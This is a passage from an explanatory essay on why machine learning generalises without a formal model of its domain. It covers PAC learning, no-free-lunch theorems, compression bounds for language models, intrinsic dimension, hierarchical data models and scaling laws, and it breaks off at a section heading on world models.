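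AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on evolutionary data. Its accuracy falls substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available, and leaving out two large sequence databases lowered its score on the CASP14 targets by 6.1 points. The force field applied at the end removes small physical impossibilities, such as overlapping atoms, but does not make the predicted structure more accurate. The network learned to position hydrogen bonds well, although Jumper and colleagues gave it no formula for scoring them.

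The facts built into these systems are mostly symmetries and constraints. They narrow the range of functions that training has to search, and training uses examples to choose among those that remain. These facts are not a formal model of the domain, because nobody can derive a protein's shape from the triangle inequality and a list of related sequences, or a definition of "cat" from the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves.

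With more data, designers have been able to remove some of this knowledge. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) that a vision network with far less built-in knowledge of images did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, but better when first trained on 300 million. AlphaFold 2 had built-in machinery that made it work the same way however a molecule was rotated. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 (2024) learns this from randomly rotated examples instead. It still takes aligned sequences of related proteins as input, but processes them with a smaller part of the network than AlphaFold 2 did.

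## How learning can be guaranteed without a model of the process

The ImageNet and CASP contests measured how well learned systems handle photographs and proteins absent from their training data, but did not explain why the systems succeed. Logically, a network that labels a million photographs correctly could be wrong about every other photograph. In 1984 Leslie Valiant published a mathematical account of when this is unlikely. He proved a guarantee about learning without needing to describe the process that produces the examples.

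### Probably approximately correct learning

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) introduces Valiant's framework with a child who looks through a picture book while an adult says which animals are dogs. X is the set of all possible pictures, and a target function f gives each picture its correct label, 1 for a dog and 0 for anything else. Each example is a picture drawn independently from a distribution D, together with its correct label. D can be any distribution, and the child knows neither f nor D.

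The learner has a set H of hypotheses, which are candidate rules for telling dogs from other animals. After m examples the learner picks one of them, h. The error of h is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a new picture from the same distribution:

error(h) = Pr[ h(x) ≠ f(x) ], with x drawn from D

Learning succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner produces a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. People choose ε and δ in advance, and can make them as small as they like by collecting more examples.

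The name "probably approximately correct" (PAC) refers to these two allowances. The computer scientist Ernest Davis explains them in his review of Valiant's book (SIAM News, 2013) with the example of a learner who sees a sample of animals, each labelled as a mammal or not. The sample will probably contain no platypuses or echidnas, which are mammals that lay eggs. The learner may then conclude that all mammals bear live young, which is only approximately correct because it is wrong about those few animals. There is also a tiny chance that every mammal in the sample is a platypus or an echidna, and then the learner may conclude that mammals lay eggs. No method can rule out such an unlucky sample, so even an approximately correct rule can only be promised with high probability.

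Davis then supposes that 99.9% of the mammals in D are platypuses and echidnas. The learner will now very likely adopt the egg-laying rule, but under this D the rule is approximately correct, because it is wrong about only one mammal in a thousand. D supplies the examples and also determines the error, so an animal too rare to appear in the sample is also too rare to add much to the error. The guarantee can therefore hold for every possible D, and nobody has to model the process behind the data. For example, someone building a pedestrian detector needs labelled street photographs but doesn't have to model how street scenes arise.

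The framework assumes that right answers exist. Davis complained that Valiant treats PAC learning as universal when it fits only one kind of learning, from labelled examples of categories that can be defined exactly or to any desired accuracy. "Pedestrian" has no such definition, so in practice the labellers' decisions take the place of f, and the guarantee covers agreement with the labellers, whether or not they were right.

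### How many examples are enough

The simplest version of the guarantee assumes that H is finite and contains at least one hypothesis that is never wrong. The learner picks any hypothesis that agrees with all m examples. It may pick a bad one, with an error above ε, that agreed with the examples by luck.

Take a single bad hypothesis. It gives the right answer on a random example with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so the probability that it is right on all m of them is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains no more than |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them agrees with every example is at most |H| times this. The guarantee holds if the result is no larger than δ:

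|H| · e^(−εm) ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the number of examples that is enough:

m ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

D does not appear in the formula, and neither does anything else about where the pictures come from.

Suppose that 1,000 bits are enough to write down any hypothesis in H. There are 2^1000 strings of that length, so ln|H| is at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. With ε = δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and the formula gives (693 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 70,000 examples. A small team could label that many pictures in a few weeks, although H may have far more members than the observable universe has atoms. Increasing the confidence by lowering δ to one in a billion adds only about 1,600 examples.

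The formula covers the number of examples but not the computing time. Finding a hypothesis that agrees with all the examples can take too long to be practical. Servedio surveys results, including early work by Michael Kearns and Valiant, showing that some classes of function have no efficient learning algorithm if standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

The same calculation is much less useful for a large neural network. A billion parameters of 16 bits each take 16 billion bits to write down, so ln|H| is about 1.1 × 10^10. With ε and δ at 0.01 again, the formula gives about a trillion examples. Real networks generalise from far fewer. For the 2012 ImageNet winner, with 60 million parameters at 16 bits each and ε loosened to 0.15, the formula gives more than four billion photographs, but the network trained on only 1.2 million. The bound is still true, because it only gives a sufficient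 number of examples, but it cannot explain why large networks work.

### Why a learner needs a preference

The formula depends heavily on the size of H. If H contains every possible function, a learner with no preference among them learns nothing about unseen inputs. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tried six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty. If any labelling of the eight kinds is possible, the six known answers leave four possibilities for the remaining two. The table gives the share of the two bowls that each guess gets wrong.

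| Guess for the two untried kinds | Truth: both tasty | Truth: only the first tasty | Truth: only the second tasty | Truth: neither tasty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasty | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Only the first tasty | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Only the second tasty | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Neither tasty | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |

Every guess has an average error of one half, however the learner used the first six answers, and this remains true with more features. Averaged over all possible target functions, every learning method is as good as tossing a coin on inputs it has not seen. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes two scientists who choose from the same set of favourite algorithms in different ways, and finds no prior reason to prefer either one's conclusions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out the strange consequence that, on such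 an average, choosing the algorithm that does worst on held-back data is as good as choosing the one that does best.

They object to the averaging. Giving all four truths equal weight amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides each unseen label, and they call this an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) add in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that almost all the datasets in the average have no pattern. At most one string of bits in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself, but Goldblum and colleagues could greatly compress the labels of many real datasets. They also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images, gave them to networks designed for photographs, and could still prove that the networks generalise. A single broad preference for simple answers therefore suits many domains,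 because of structure in the data that the next section describes.

But the theorem does establish that every learner needs some inductive bias, and the PAC formula shows how many examples are needed without one. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million different inputs. If H contains every function of those inputs, the formula gives about 73 million examples for ε = δ = 0.01. That is about 70 times the number of inputs, so the learner would do no worse by recording the answer for every input. If H contains only conjunctions, rules such as "warm-blooded and hairy and not scaly", the formula gives about 2,700 examples, because there are only 3^20 such rules: each one can require, forbid or ignore each feature.

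Learning therefore needs no model of the domain, but it does need a class of hypotheses, or a preference among hypotheses, that suits the domain. This is a much weaker requirement than a formal model. Someone can assume that a conjunction will pick out mammals without knowing how mammals evolved or how common each species is. If no conjunction fits, the high error on the training examples will show that the assumption was wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that most standard methods work this way. These methods take the data and a hypothesis class as inputs, and are guaranteed to do about as well as the class allows.

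### The same distribution in training and in use

The guarantee depends mostly on the other assumption, that future inputs will come from the same distribution D as the examples. Training data cannot reveal a failure of this assumption. Servedio compares the learner to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Valiant's definition of learning includes a warning about a world that suddenly changes, because it has to allow for induction not being logically fail-safe.

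Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong about every street photograph that shows snow and right about all the others. If one photograph in 200 shows snow, its error is 0.5%, below an ε of 1%. In a city where 30% of photographs show snow, its error rises to 30%. The theorem still holds, because it only bounds the error on D. Davis's learner would have the same problem. The egg-laying rule is approximately correct in a world full of platypuses, but in an ordinary zoo it would reject nearly every mammal.

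PAC learning is attractive because nobody has to describe D, but without a description to compare with the new city, distribution shift is hard to rule out. The examples may also not be independent. A thousand successive frames from one car's camera show much the same street, so they give much less information than a thousand independent samples. Using a system can also change the data it receives, as when thieves adapt to a bank's fraud detector.

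Even when D stays the same, ε bounds only the average error. Unlike a formal proof, a PAC guarantee allows some errors, and it doesn't specify which inputs they fall on. A 1% error rate could be spread evenly across all photographs, or every error could be on a photograph of a person in a wheelchair.

### Tighter bounds from compression

The figure of a trillion examples came from treating every setting of a billion parameters as equally plausible. Researchers have obtained much better bounds by favouring simple hypotheses. Before looking at the data, they give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

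error on new data ≤ error on training data + √( ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / 2m )

This version does not need a perfect hypothesis. If the weight P(h) halves with every extra bit needed to write h down, then ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the compressed length of h in bits. A network with a billion parameters therefore counts as simple if it can be compressed into a small file without spoiling its fit to the training data.

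A bound is vacuous if it guarantees no better performance than random guessing. The classical bounds for neural networks were vacuous because such networks can fit even random labels, which contain nothing to learn. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes later progress. Dziugaite and Roy found a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and others later used compression to find such bounds for networks trained on ImageNet.

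Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, produced the first such bounds for language models. They used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design and built the compression into training. The network starts from random parameter values, which anyone can regenerate from a short seed. Training can then change those values only in a limited number of ways, also fixed in advance by the seed, so a short list of numbers describes the finished model. The upper bound on the error rate of the model's best guess at the next token (a word or part of a word) was 96.41%, while random guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time. The certified model often writes ungrammatical text, and although an ordinary GPT-2 writes better, the bound for it is vacuous.

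The result was weak partly because the words in a text depend on one another, so the team had to use whole documents as its independent samples. A collection has far fewer documents than tokens. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses a theorem that allows each item in a sequence to depend on the earlier ones. All 1.2 trillion tokens of a dataset could then count as samples, so the models needed less compression. The models were already trained, and other researchers had rounded their parameters to two bits each. For Meta's LLaMA2, the bound on the error was 47.50% with 7 billion parameters and 58.26% with 70 billion.

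These models write good text, and their bounds reflect more than word frequencies. For a small GPT-2, the 2024 team proved a loss of at most 7.6 bits per token, while the best bound for a table of which words follow which was 10.5. But the new theorem covers less, because it applies only to contexts that occur in the dataset, with just the next token drawn afresh. This restriction matters less in antibody design, where biologists start from a known sequence and consider changing one amino acid at a time. There the bound on the error was as low as 19.40%.

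The larger LLaMA2 has the weaker bound because its file is much bigger, although larger models predict text better. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) came closer to explaining this. It studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget, and found bounds that improve with size. In a typical case, the gap between the loss on training text and the expected loss is at most 1.8 nats per token. (A loss of L nats means the model gives the right token a geometric mean probability of e^(−L).) The training loss in such a case is about 2 nats, or a probability of 14%. Adding the gap gives a guaranteed probability of at least about 2%, compared with 0.002% for random guessing among 50,000 tokens.

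*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the tightest bounds so far for billion-parameter models. Its method compresses the course of training instead of the finished parameters. A teacher network learns from real text. A student network generates candidate passages for its own training, and the teacher picks which of them to use. Anyone who has the student's starting point and the list of picks can repeat the training and recover the student exactly, so the list serves as a compressed file. The list is short because a pick takes few bits to record when teacher and student nearly agree. With 20 tokens per parameter, it comes to about one bit per parameter, and less as the models grow. The team calculated the list's length without writing it out, since finding suitable passages could take impossibly long. The method also predicts overfitting. On a dataset of 100 million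 tokens, the guarantee was best after about one pass and got worse with repetition.

A bound of this kind certifies the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* objects that the bounds in both papers by Lotfi's group may not hold for the original network, and Qiu and colleagues likewise certify the student but not the teacher. The language-model bounds concern average success at predicting text, not whether an answer is true or safe. In their 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues found weaker bounds for the versions of LLaMA2 tuned for conversation than for the raw models. None of the bounds covers text from a different source than the training data.

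Fresh test data gives a much tighter estimate of a finished model's error rate than the compression bounds do, as a later section describes. The bounds are more valuable as an explanation, because they are good evidence that large networks generalise because what they learn is far simpler than their parameter counts suggest. Finzi and colleagues admit that their argument does not explain why what the networks learn is so simple, and part of the answer has to lie in the data.

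## What structure in natural data makes it learnable

Large networks can succeed by learning something simple only if photographs, sentences and proteins have simple descriptions, which most imaginable data do not.

### The curse of dimensionality

A greyscale photograph with a million pixels, each at one of 256 brightness levels, is one of 256^1,000,000 possible images. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would be a list with a separate entry for each image. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) points out that the universe has only about 10^78 atoms, so nobody could store such a list, let alone learn it from examples.

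Suppose instead that similar images always have similar answers. A learner can then copy the answer from the most similar example it has seen, as long as that example is similar enough. With P examples spread through a space of d dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks only in proportion to P^(−1/d). Halving the distance therefore takes 2^d times as many examples: twice as many on a line, four times on a square and 1,024 times in ten dimensions. For images with a million pixels, the factor is 2^1,000,000. Richard Bellman named this problem the curse of dimensionality.

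The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition learned to recognise objects from 1.2 million photographs. A generic problem with one dimension per pixel would need far more examples, so object recognition cannot be generic. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues conclude in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) that the tasks networks can learn must be highly structured. Researchers have several ideas about what that structure is.

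### Low intrinsic dimension

One well-known dataset contains 698 pictures of a sculpted face in which only the camera's position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary. Each picture has 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 values, but those three numbers determine all of them. The pictures therefore lie on a curved three-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the dataset's intrinsic dimension is three. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural photographs also lie on or near a surface of low dimension. If so, the exponent in the curse of dimensionality would be the intrinsic dimension instead of the number of pixels.

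Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this number for several image datasets. Their method relies on the fact that, on a surface of dimension m, the number of data points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^m. Let T_j(x) be the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour in the dataset. The estimate at x from its k nearest neighbours is

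m(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ ln( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) ]^(−1), summing over j from 1 to k−1

In a high-dimensional space, the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. The ratios of their distances are then close to 1 and the logarithms of those ratios close to 0, which makes the estimate large. Combining the estimates from many images gave ImageNet an intrinsic dimension of 26 to 43, depending on the number of neighbours, k, although each image contains 150,528 colour values. The intrinsic dimension was 7 to 13 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

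Pope and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. They used an image generator that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture, and capped the intrinsic dimension of the pictures at 16, 32 or 64 by letting only that many numbers vary. They then trained networks to tell pictures of basenjis from pictures of beagles. The networks needed more examples to reach the same error when more numbers varied, but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little or no difference. Real datasets with higher estimated dimensions were mostly harder to learn too, but there were exceptions, and Pope and colleagues concluded that dimension is not the only property that matters.

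Later work has cast doubt on the estimates themselves. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) estimates intrinsic dimension using diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images. When a little noise is added to an image, the quickest way to remove it is to move the image straight back to the surface. Repeating this with different noise reveals all the directions that lead off the surface, and the number of remaining directions is the intrinsic dimension. The table compares this method with the one Pope's group used. In the artificial images, the number of squares or blurred blobs determines the true dimension.

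| Images | True dimension | Nearest-neighbour estimate | Diffusion estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Squares | 20 | 14–15 | 22 |
| Squares | 100 | 34–38 | 100 |
| Blurred blobs | 100 | 35–40 | 98 |
| MNIST digits | Unknown | 13–14 | 66 (digit 1) to 152 (digit 9) |

As a check on MNIST, Stanczuk and colleagues trained networks to compress each digit into a fixed number of values and then rebuild it. The rebuilt digits were still improving quickly at 14 values, and the improvement levelled off near 152. Pope's group had seen a similar problem in their tests, where the estimate stopped rising at about 32 for dog pictures with 64 or 128 free numbers. Even for the sculpted face, estimates from eight methods compared in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranged from 3.5 to 25.7 dimensions.

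Comparisons between estimates can also mislead. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove that the layers of most standard networks cannot increase the intrinsic dimension of the data passing through them. Yet when researchers apply the usual estimators layer by layer, the estimates nearly always rise in the early layers. The experiment with basenjis and beagles is more reliable than the figure for ImageNet because Pope's group set the number of free inputs and did not have to estimate it.

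But low dimension would be only a partial explanation even if the estimates were right. In 43 dimensions, halving the distance between neighbours still takes 2^43 (about nine trillion) times as many examples. Fewer would be needed if the right answer changed very smoothly from one image to the next, but Cagnetta and colleagues calculate that the required smoothness is unrealistic. They add that older methods, which compare whole images by overall similarity, benefit from low dimension and smoothness as much as deep networks do. Deep networks far outperform those methods on many image datasets, so they must benefit from something else as well.

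### Locality, symmetry and hierarchy

Lin and colleagues looked for the missing structure in physics. They describe a kind of data by its surprisal, −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the data x. One of their examples is a recording of air pressure at n successive moments. In general the surprisal could be any function of the n readings. Three assumptions simplify it enormously, as a recording with 1,000 readings shows:

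- If each reading and each pair of readings contributes one term, the surprisal is a polynomial of degree two, with (n+1)(n+2)/2 coefficients, or 501,501.
- If only neighbouring readings interact, about 2n coefficients remain, or 2,000.
- If the same rule applies at every moment, only three remain.

Physics gives some reason to expect each of these properties. Its basic equations involve polynomials of low degree, usually between two and four. Things directly affect only what is next to them (locality), and the laws are the same everywhere (symmetry). Convolutional networks have locality and this symmetry built in.

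Lin and colleagues argue that a photograph of a cat, though complicated, is produced by a sequence of simple steps. In their deliberately oversimplified example, one bit decides between cat and dog, and further random choices settle the animal's colouring, shape and posture. The laws of optics then turn the animal into a flat image, which gets a position, a size and a background. Each step has a short description, although nobody could write down the distribution of the finished images directly. Lin and colleagues prove that a classifier can reverse these steps one at a time without losing any available information about the label, which favours networks with many layers. They also prove that some calculations need far more units without depth. For example, a network with a single hidden layer needs 2^n units to multiply n numbers, or about a million for n = 20.

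Lin and colleagues caution that recording only some of a simple system's variables, or recording them in a scrambled form, usually produces complicated data. A camera does something like this when one object hides another. They also address how large a network has to be, but leave open how many examples it needs.

### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta and colleagues studied how many examples a network needs using an artificial dataset called the random hierarchy model, which works like a grammar. A class label expands into s features, each of these into s smaller features, and so on for L levels. A picture, for example, might consist of a face, a body and a background, and the face of eyes, a nose and a mouth. Every feature has m alternative expansions, called synonyms, and no two features share an expansion, so the label is never ambiguous. The researchers choose the rules at random and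 then keep them fixed. The network receives only the bottom row of features and the label.

Take eight classes (n_c = 8), with s = 2, m = 4 and L = 6, and a vocabulary of eight features at each level. A label expands into one of four pairs, each member of the pair expands into one of four further pairs, and after six levels there are 2^6 = 64 features. Producing them takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 choices among four options, so the number of possible inputs is

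8 · 4^63 ≈ 7 × 10^38

A deep network needs only about n_c · m^L examples to learn the task:

8 · 4^6 = 32,768

This formula estimates how many examples a learner needs to identify synonyms by counting. The first two features of the input can form 32 valid pairs (four expansions for each of eight features). Synonyms are equally common within any class because they come from the same parent feature, while the frequencies of other pairs differ from class to class. Each class can produce the first pair by 4^6 = 4,096 routes, or about 128 for each valid pair. Since the rules are random, the number of routes to a given pair varies between classes by roughly 1/√128, or 9%, and the learner has to detect differences of this size. With P examples, each combination of a class and a pair occurs about P/256 times, and counts of that size have a relative random error of roughly 1/√(P/256). The error equals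 the difference when P/256 = 128, which gives P = 32,768. In the general calculation, the size of the vocabulary cancels out, leaving n_c · m^L.

A learner that has found the synonyms can replace each pair with its parent feature. This reduces 64 features to 32, then 16, and eventually to the label. Trained networks appear to do something similar. The test error of deep convolutional networks fell sharply near the predicted number of examples. At the same point, their later layers stopped reacting when Cagnetta and colleagues exchanged one synonym for another. Networks with one hidden layer had to see a substantial fraction of all possible inputs, and so did deep networks trained in a way that prevented them from learning new features. (The formula is accurate only when m is large, so 32,768 is an order of magnitude.)

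These tasks were learnable even though they lacked the properties that the earlier explanations relied on. With some settings, the model generates every possible string of features, so the data do not lie on a low-dimensional surface. Changing one feature can change the label, so the label is not a smooth function of the features either.

However, hierarchy is not enough. Deep networks did little better than guessing when the rules made every pair equally common in all classes, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Those rules kept the hierarchy but removed the clues that counting relies on. The network needs parts of the input to reveal something about the whole. Natural images usually meet this condition, since a patch of fur alone makes "cat" more likely. Encrypted messages lack such clues because cryptographers design ciphers to make their output look random.

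The evidence that real images resemble the model is thin. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues chose plausible values of ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. With these values, the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody measured those values from photographs, and real features are often ambiguous. Some features are also much more common than others in real data. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) adds this to the model and finds that the classification error eventually declines gradually, as it does for real datasets, instead of dropping suddenly.

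### A preference for simple functions

The rules in the worked example take 1,152 bits to write down. There are six levels with 32 expansions each, and every expansion is a pair of features from a vocabulary of eight, which takes six bits. These rules determine the label of each of the 7 × 10^38 inputs. Under Valiant's formula for a finite set of hypotheses, about 80,000 examples are enough to learn a rule of that length (with ε = δ = 0.01).

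The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. It depends somewhat on the programming language, and no algorithm can compute it in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on it. Goldblum and colleagues use this measure of simplicity in their reply to the no-free-lunch theorem.

A learner can prefer simple functions without being restricted to them. Someone fitting a curve to data could allow only straight lines, or could allow any curve but favour smooth ones. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the second approach a soft inductive bias. The learner can represent very complicated functions, but chooses a simple one if it fits the data equally well. This preference helps explain why a network large enough to memorise random labels can still generalise from real ones. Wilson argues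 that the same behaviour occurs in other kinds of model, and that existing theory, including compression-based bounds, already accounts for it.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), by Chris Mingard and colleagues, gives direct evidence that networks have such a preference. It studies small networks that take a few yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or no. With seven inputs there are 2^128 possible functions, nearly all of them patternless. But when the researchers set a network's parameters at random, simple functions came up far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. Making the initial parameters more variable weakened this preference, and the networks then generalised worse on simple targets.

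The preference for simplicity can also be harmful. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, "green background" may be a simpler rule than one based on the cow's shape, and it fits the examples just as well, but it fails when a cow is on a beach. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that networks did better on some tasks, including some with tabular data, when given a preference for more complex functions. A function with a short description is also not necessarily simple for a network. The version of the random hierarchy model without clues has a rulebook just as short as the ordinary one, so a learner with unlimited computing time could find it from a modest number of examples, but the deep networks could not.

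### Records left by the process

In the random hierarchy model, the rules generate the data directly. Real datasets can also contain traces of rules that nobody meant to record. Protein sequences are the clearest example.

Biologists obtain the sequences by reading DNA, which doesn't explicitly describe the folded shape. Suppose two positions touch in the folded protein and attract each other because one holds a positively charged amino acid and the other a negatively charged one. A mutation that makes both positive pushes them apart. The protein may then misfold, and organisms that carry it leave fewer descendants. A second mutation that makes the originally positive position negative can repair the damage. A biologist who lines up the versions of this protein from 1,000 species might find positive–negative in 500 of them and negative–positive in the rest. Each position is positive in half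 the species, so if the two were independent, positive–negative would have a frequency of 0.25. Its actual frequency is 0.5. The difference is a covariance, and it is evidence that the two positions touch.

Two positions in a protein can vary together without touching. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also tend to vary together. To account for this, Debora Marks, Lucy Colwell and colleagues fitted a single probability distribution to all the sequences in a protein family, with a term for each position and a term for each pair of positions (*Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, 2011). Pairs that vary together only through a third position get a weak term. They used the strong pairs to compute the approximate folds of 15 proteins, with errors of about 3 to 5 ångströms over most of the chain. The surprisal of their distribution is a degree-two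 polynomial, the form that Lin and colleagues expect to be common.

Evolution has in effect tested an enormous number of proteins and kept those that worked, but the surviving sequences are an incomplete record. Related species share ancestors, so 1,000 sequences contain less information than 1,000 independent samples. Two positions may also vary together because both help bind the same molecule, and the record contains no information about proteins that never arose.

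Text is a similar record. People write about a world they know, so the statistics of their words reflect facts about it. For example, newspapers mention nearby cities together more often than distant ones. *Language encodes geographical information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) used this pattern to estimate the locations of the 50 largest American cities from how their names occur in newspaper text. Similarly, sentences about dropped glasses usually go on to mention breakage, although few writers state that glass is fragile.

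But writers also leave out what everyone knows and report what is unusual. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme showed in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) that writers mention people being murdered far more often than people inhaling. Frequencies in text are therefore a poor guide to frequencies in the world. A dataset may also lack the relevant record altogether, which may be why millions of measurements of undisturbed cells helped so little in predicting the effects of altering a gene.

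### Predicting learning from the statistics of the data

If structure in the data makes learning possible, measuring that structure should help predict how well a network will learn. Developers have known for years that a language model's loss, its average surprisal per token, falls as a power of the amount of training text, but no theory predicted the exponent. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) now derives it from two measurements of the text itself, using an argument similar to the one about counting synonyms.

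The first is how quickly the connection between tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n places apart they calculate the same kind of covariance as in the protein example, and its strength falls roughly as n^(−β). With P tokens of training text, the random error in these covariances is proportional to P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect connections only up to a distance n* at which the two are equal:

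n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second measurement is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards a minimum, and the remaining excess shrinks as n^(−γ). Replacing n with n* gives the prediction for a model trained on P tokens:

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much text should reduce the excess loss by about 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141 and the predicted reduction is about 28%. The researchers trained small models from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the losses closely followed the predicted slopes, with nothing adjusted to make them fit.

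The tests were small. The distance n* reached at most a few tens of tokens, less than a paragraph, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and use contexts of more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues had to measure γ with trained networks because long contexts cannot be counted directly, though networks of different designs gave consistent values. Their theory assumes that a network quickly learns to use everything within n* well, which they do not expect of shallow networks. Power laws in learning may also have sources other than power laws in the text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found them in models trained on random walks on graphs, where the data had no explicit power-law structure.

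*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) gives a comparable result for images with a simpler learning method. Kernel regression predicts an answer by weighting the training examples according to a fixed measure of similarity. The paper predicts how its error falls with more examples on ImageNet and two other image datasets, using only the covariances between pixel values and a breakdown of the target function into polynomials. Simple neural networks also learned those polynomials in the predicted order, but the full theory does not yet extend to the deep networks used for images.

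### Structure without a formal model

There is good evidence that natural data have structure that a learner can exploit, but this does not amount to a formal model of the domain. We can use γ and β to calculate how fast a language model will improve with more text, but not to derive a sensible reply to a question or decide whether a given reply is true. Similarly, an intrinsic dimension of 43 would give the number of variables without identifying them.

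The random hierarchy model is a formal model. Anyone with its 1,152 bits of rules can list the valid inputs, derive the right label for each, and try to prove that a classifier always returns it. Photographs may well have a similar hierarchy, but nobody has the rules for it. In the emergency-braking example, knowing that the camera's images of people in the road lie near some low-dimensional surface would not help a verifier decide whether a particular array of pixels shows a person in the road.

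## Whether trained networks contain a model of their domain

Nobody has the rules that generate photographs or sentences, but a network that handles them well may have learned some of those rules. If it has, scientists might be able to extract the missing formal model from the network instead of discovering it themselves. Researchers have mostly looked for such models in domains with known rules, such as board games, street maps and planetary orbits, because those are the only domains where they can check what a network learned against the true rules.

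### What would count as a model

Researchers disagree about what it takes for a network to have a model of its domain, or "world model". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Experimenters have tested networks for at least three properties:

- State tracking: the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) encode the current state of the domain, such as where the pieces stand on a board.
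- Consistency: the network's predictions follow the domain's rules, so that two histories leading to the same state get the same continuations.
- Transfer: the network behaves correctly in situations or tasks unlike those it trained on.

Good predictions alone prove little. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far in a table, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, think it unhelpful to call such a table a model of the game. They define state tracking precisely, with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Let w be the true state of the living room, α(w) the image from the robot's camera, and φ(w) a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into activations. The network contains the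 simplified description if some simple function g can recover it from those activations:

g( f₁( α(w) ) ) = φ(w)

Researchers call g a probe and fit it to examples for which they know the right answer. It has to be simple, usually a weighted sum, because a complicated probe could work out the robot's position from the image by itself.

Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can recover φ(w) directly from the input. For example, word statistics already reflect where cities are, so a map found inside a language model may reveal more about text than about the network. The model counts as causal only if the network uses it. Researchers test this by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes as the model predicts.

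The definition also applies where no formal model exists, but then people have to supply φ. A network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Nobody has an exact definition of a reviewer's mood, so researchers could only compare the unit with human labels, whereas in a board game they can compare activations with the true position.

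### A board that the network never saw

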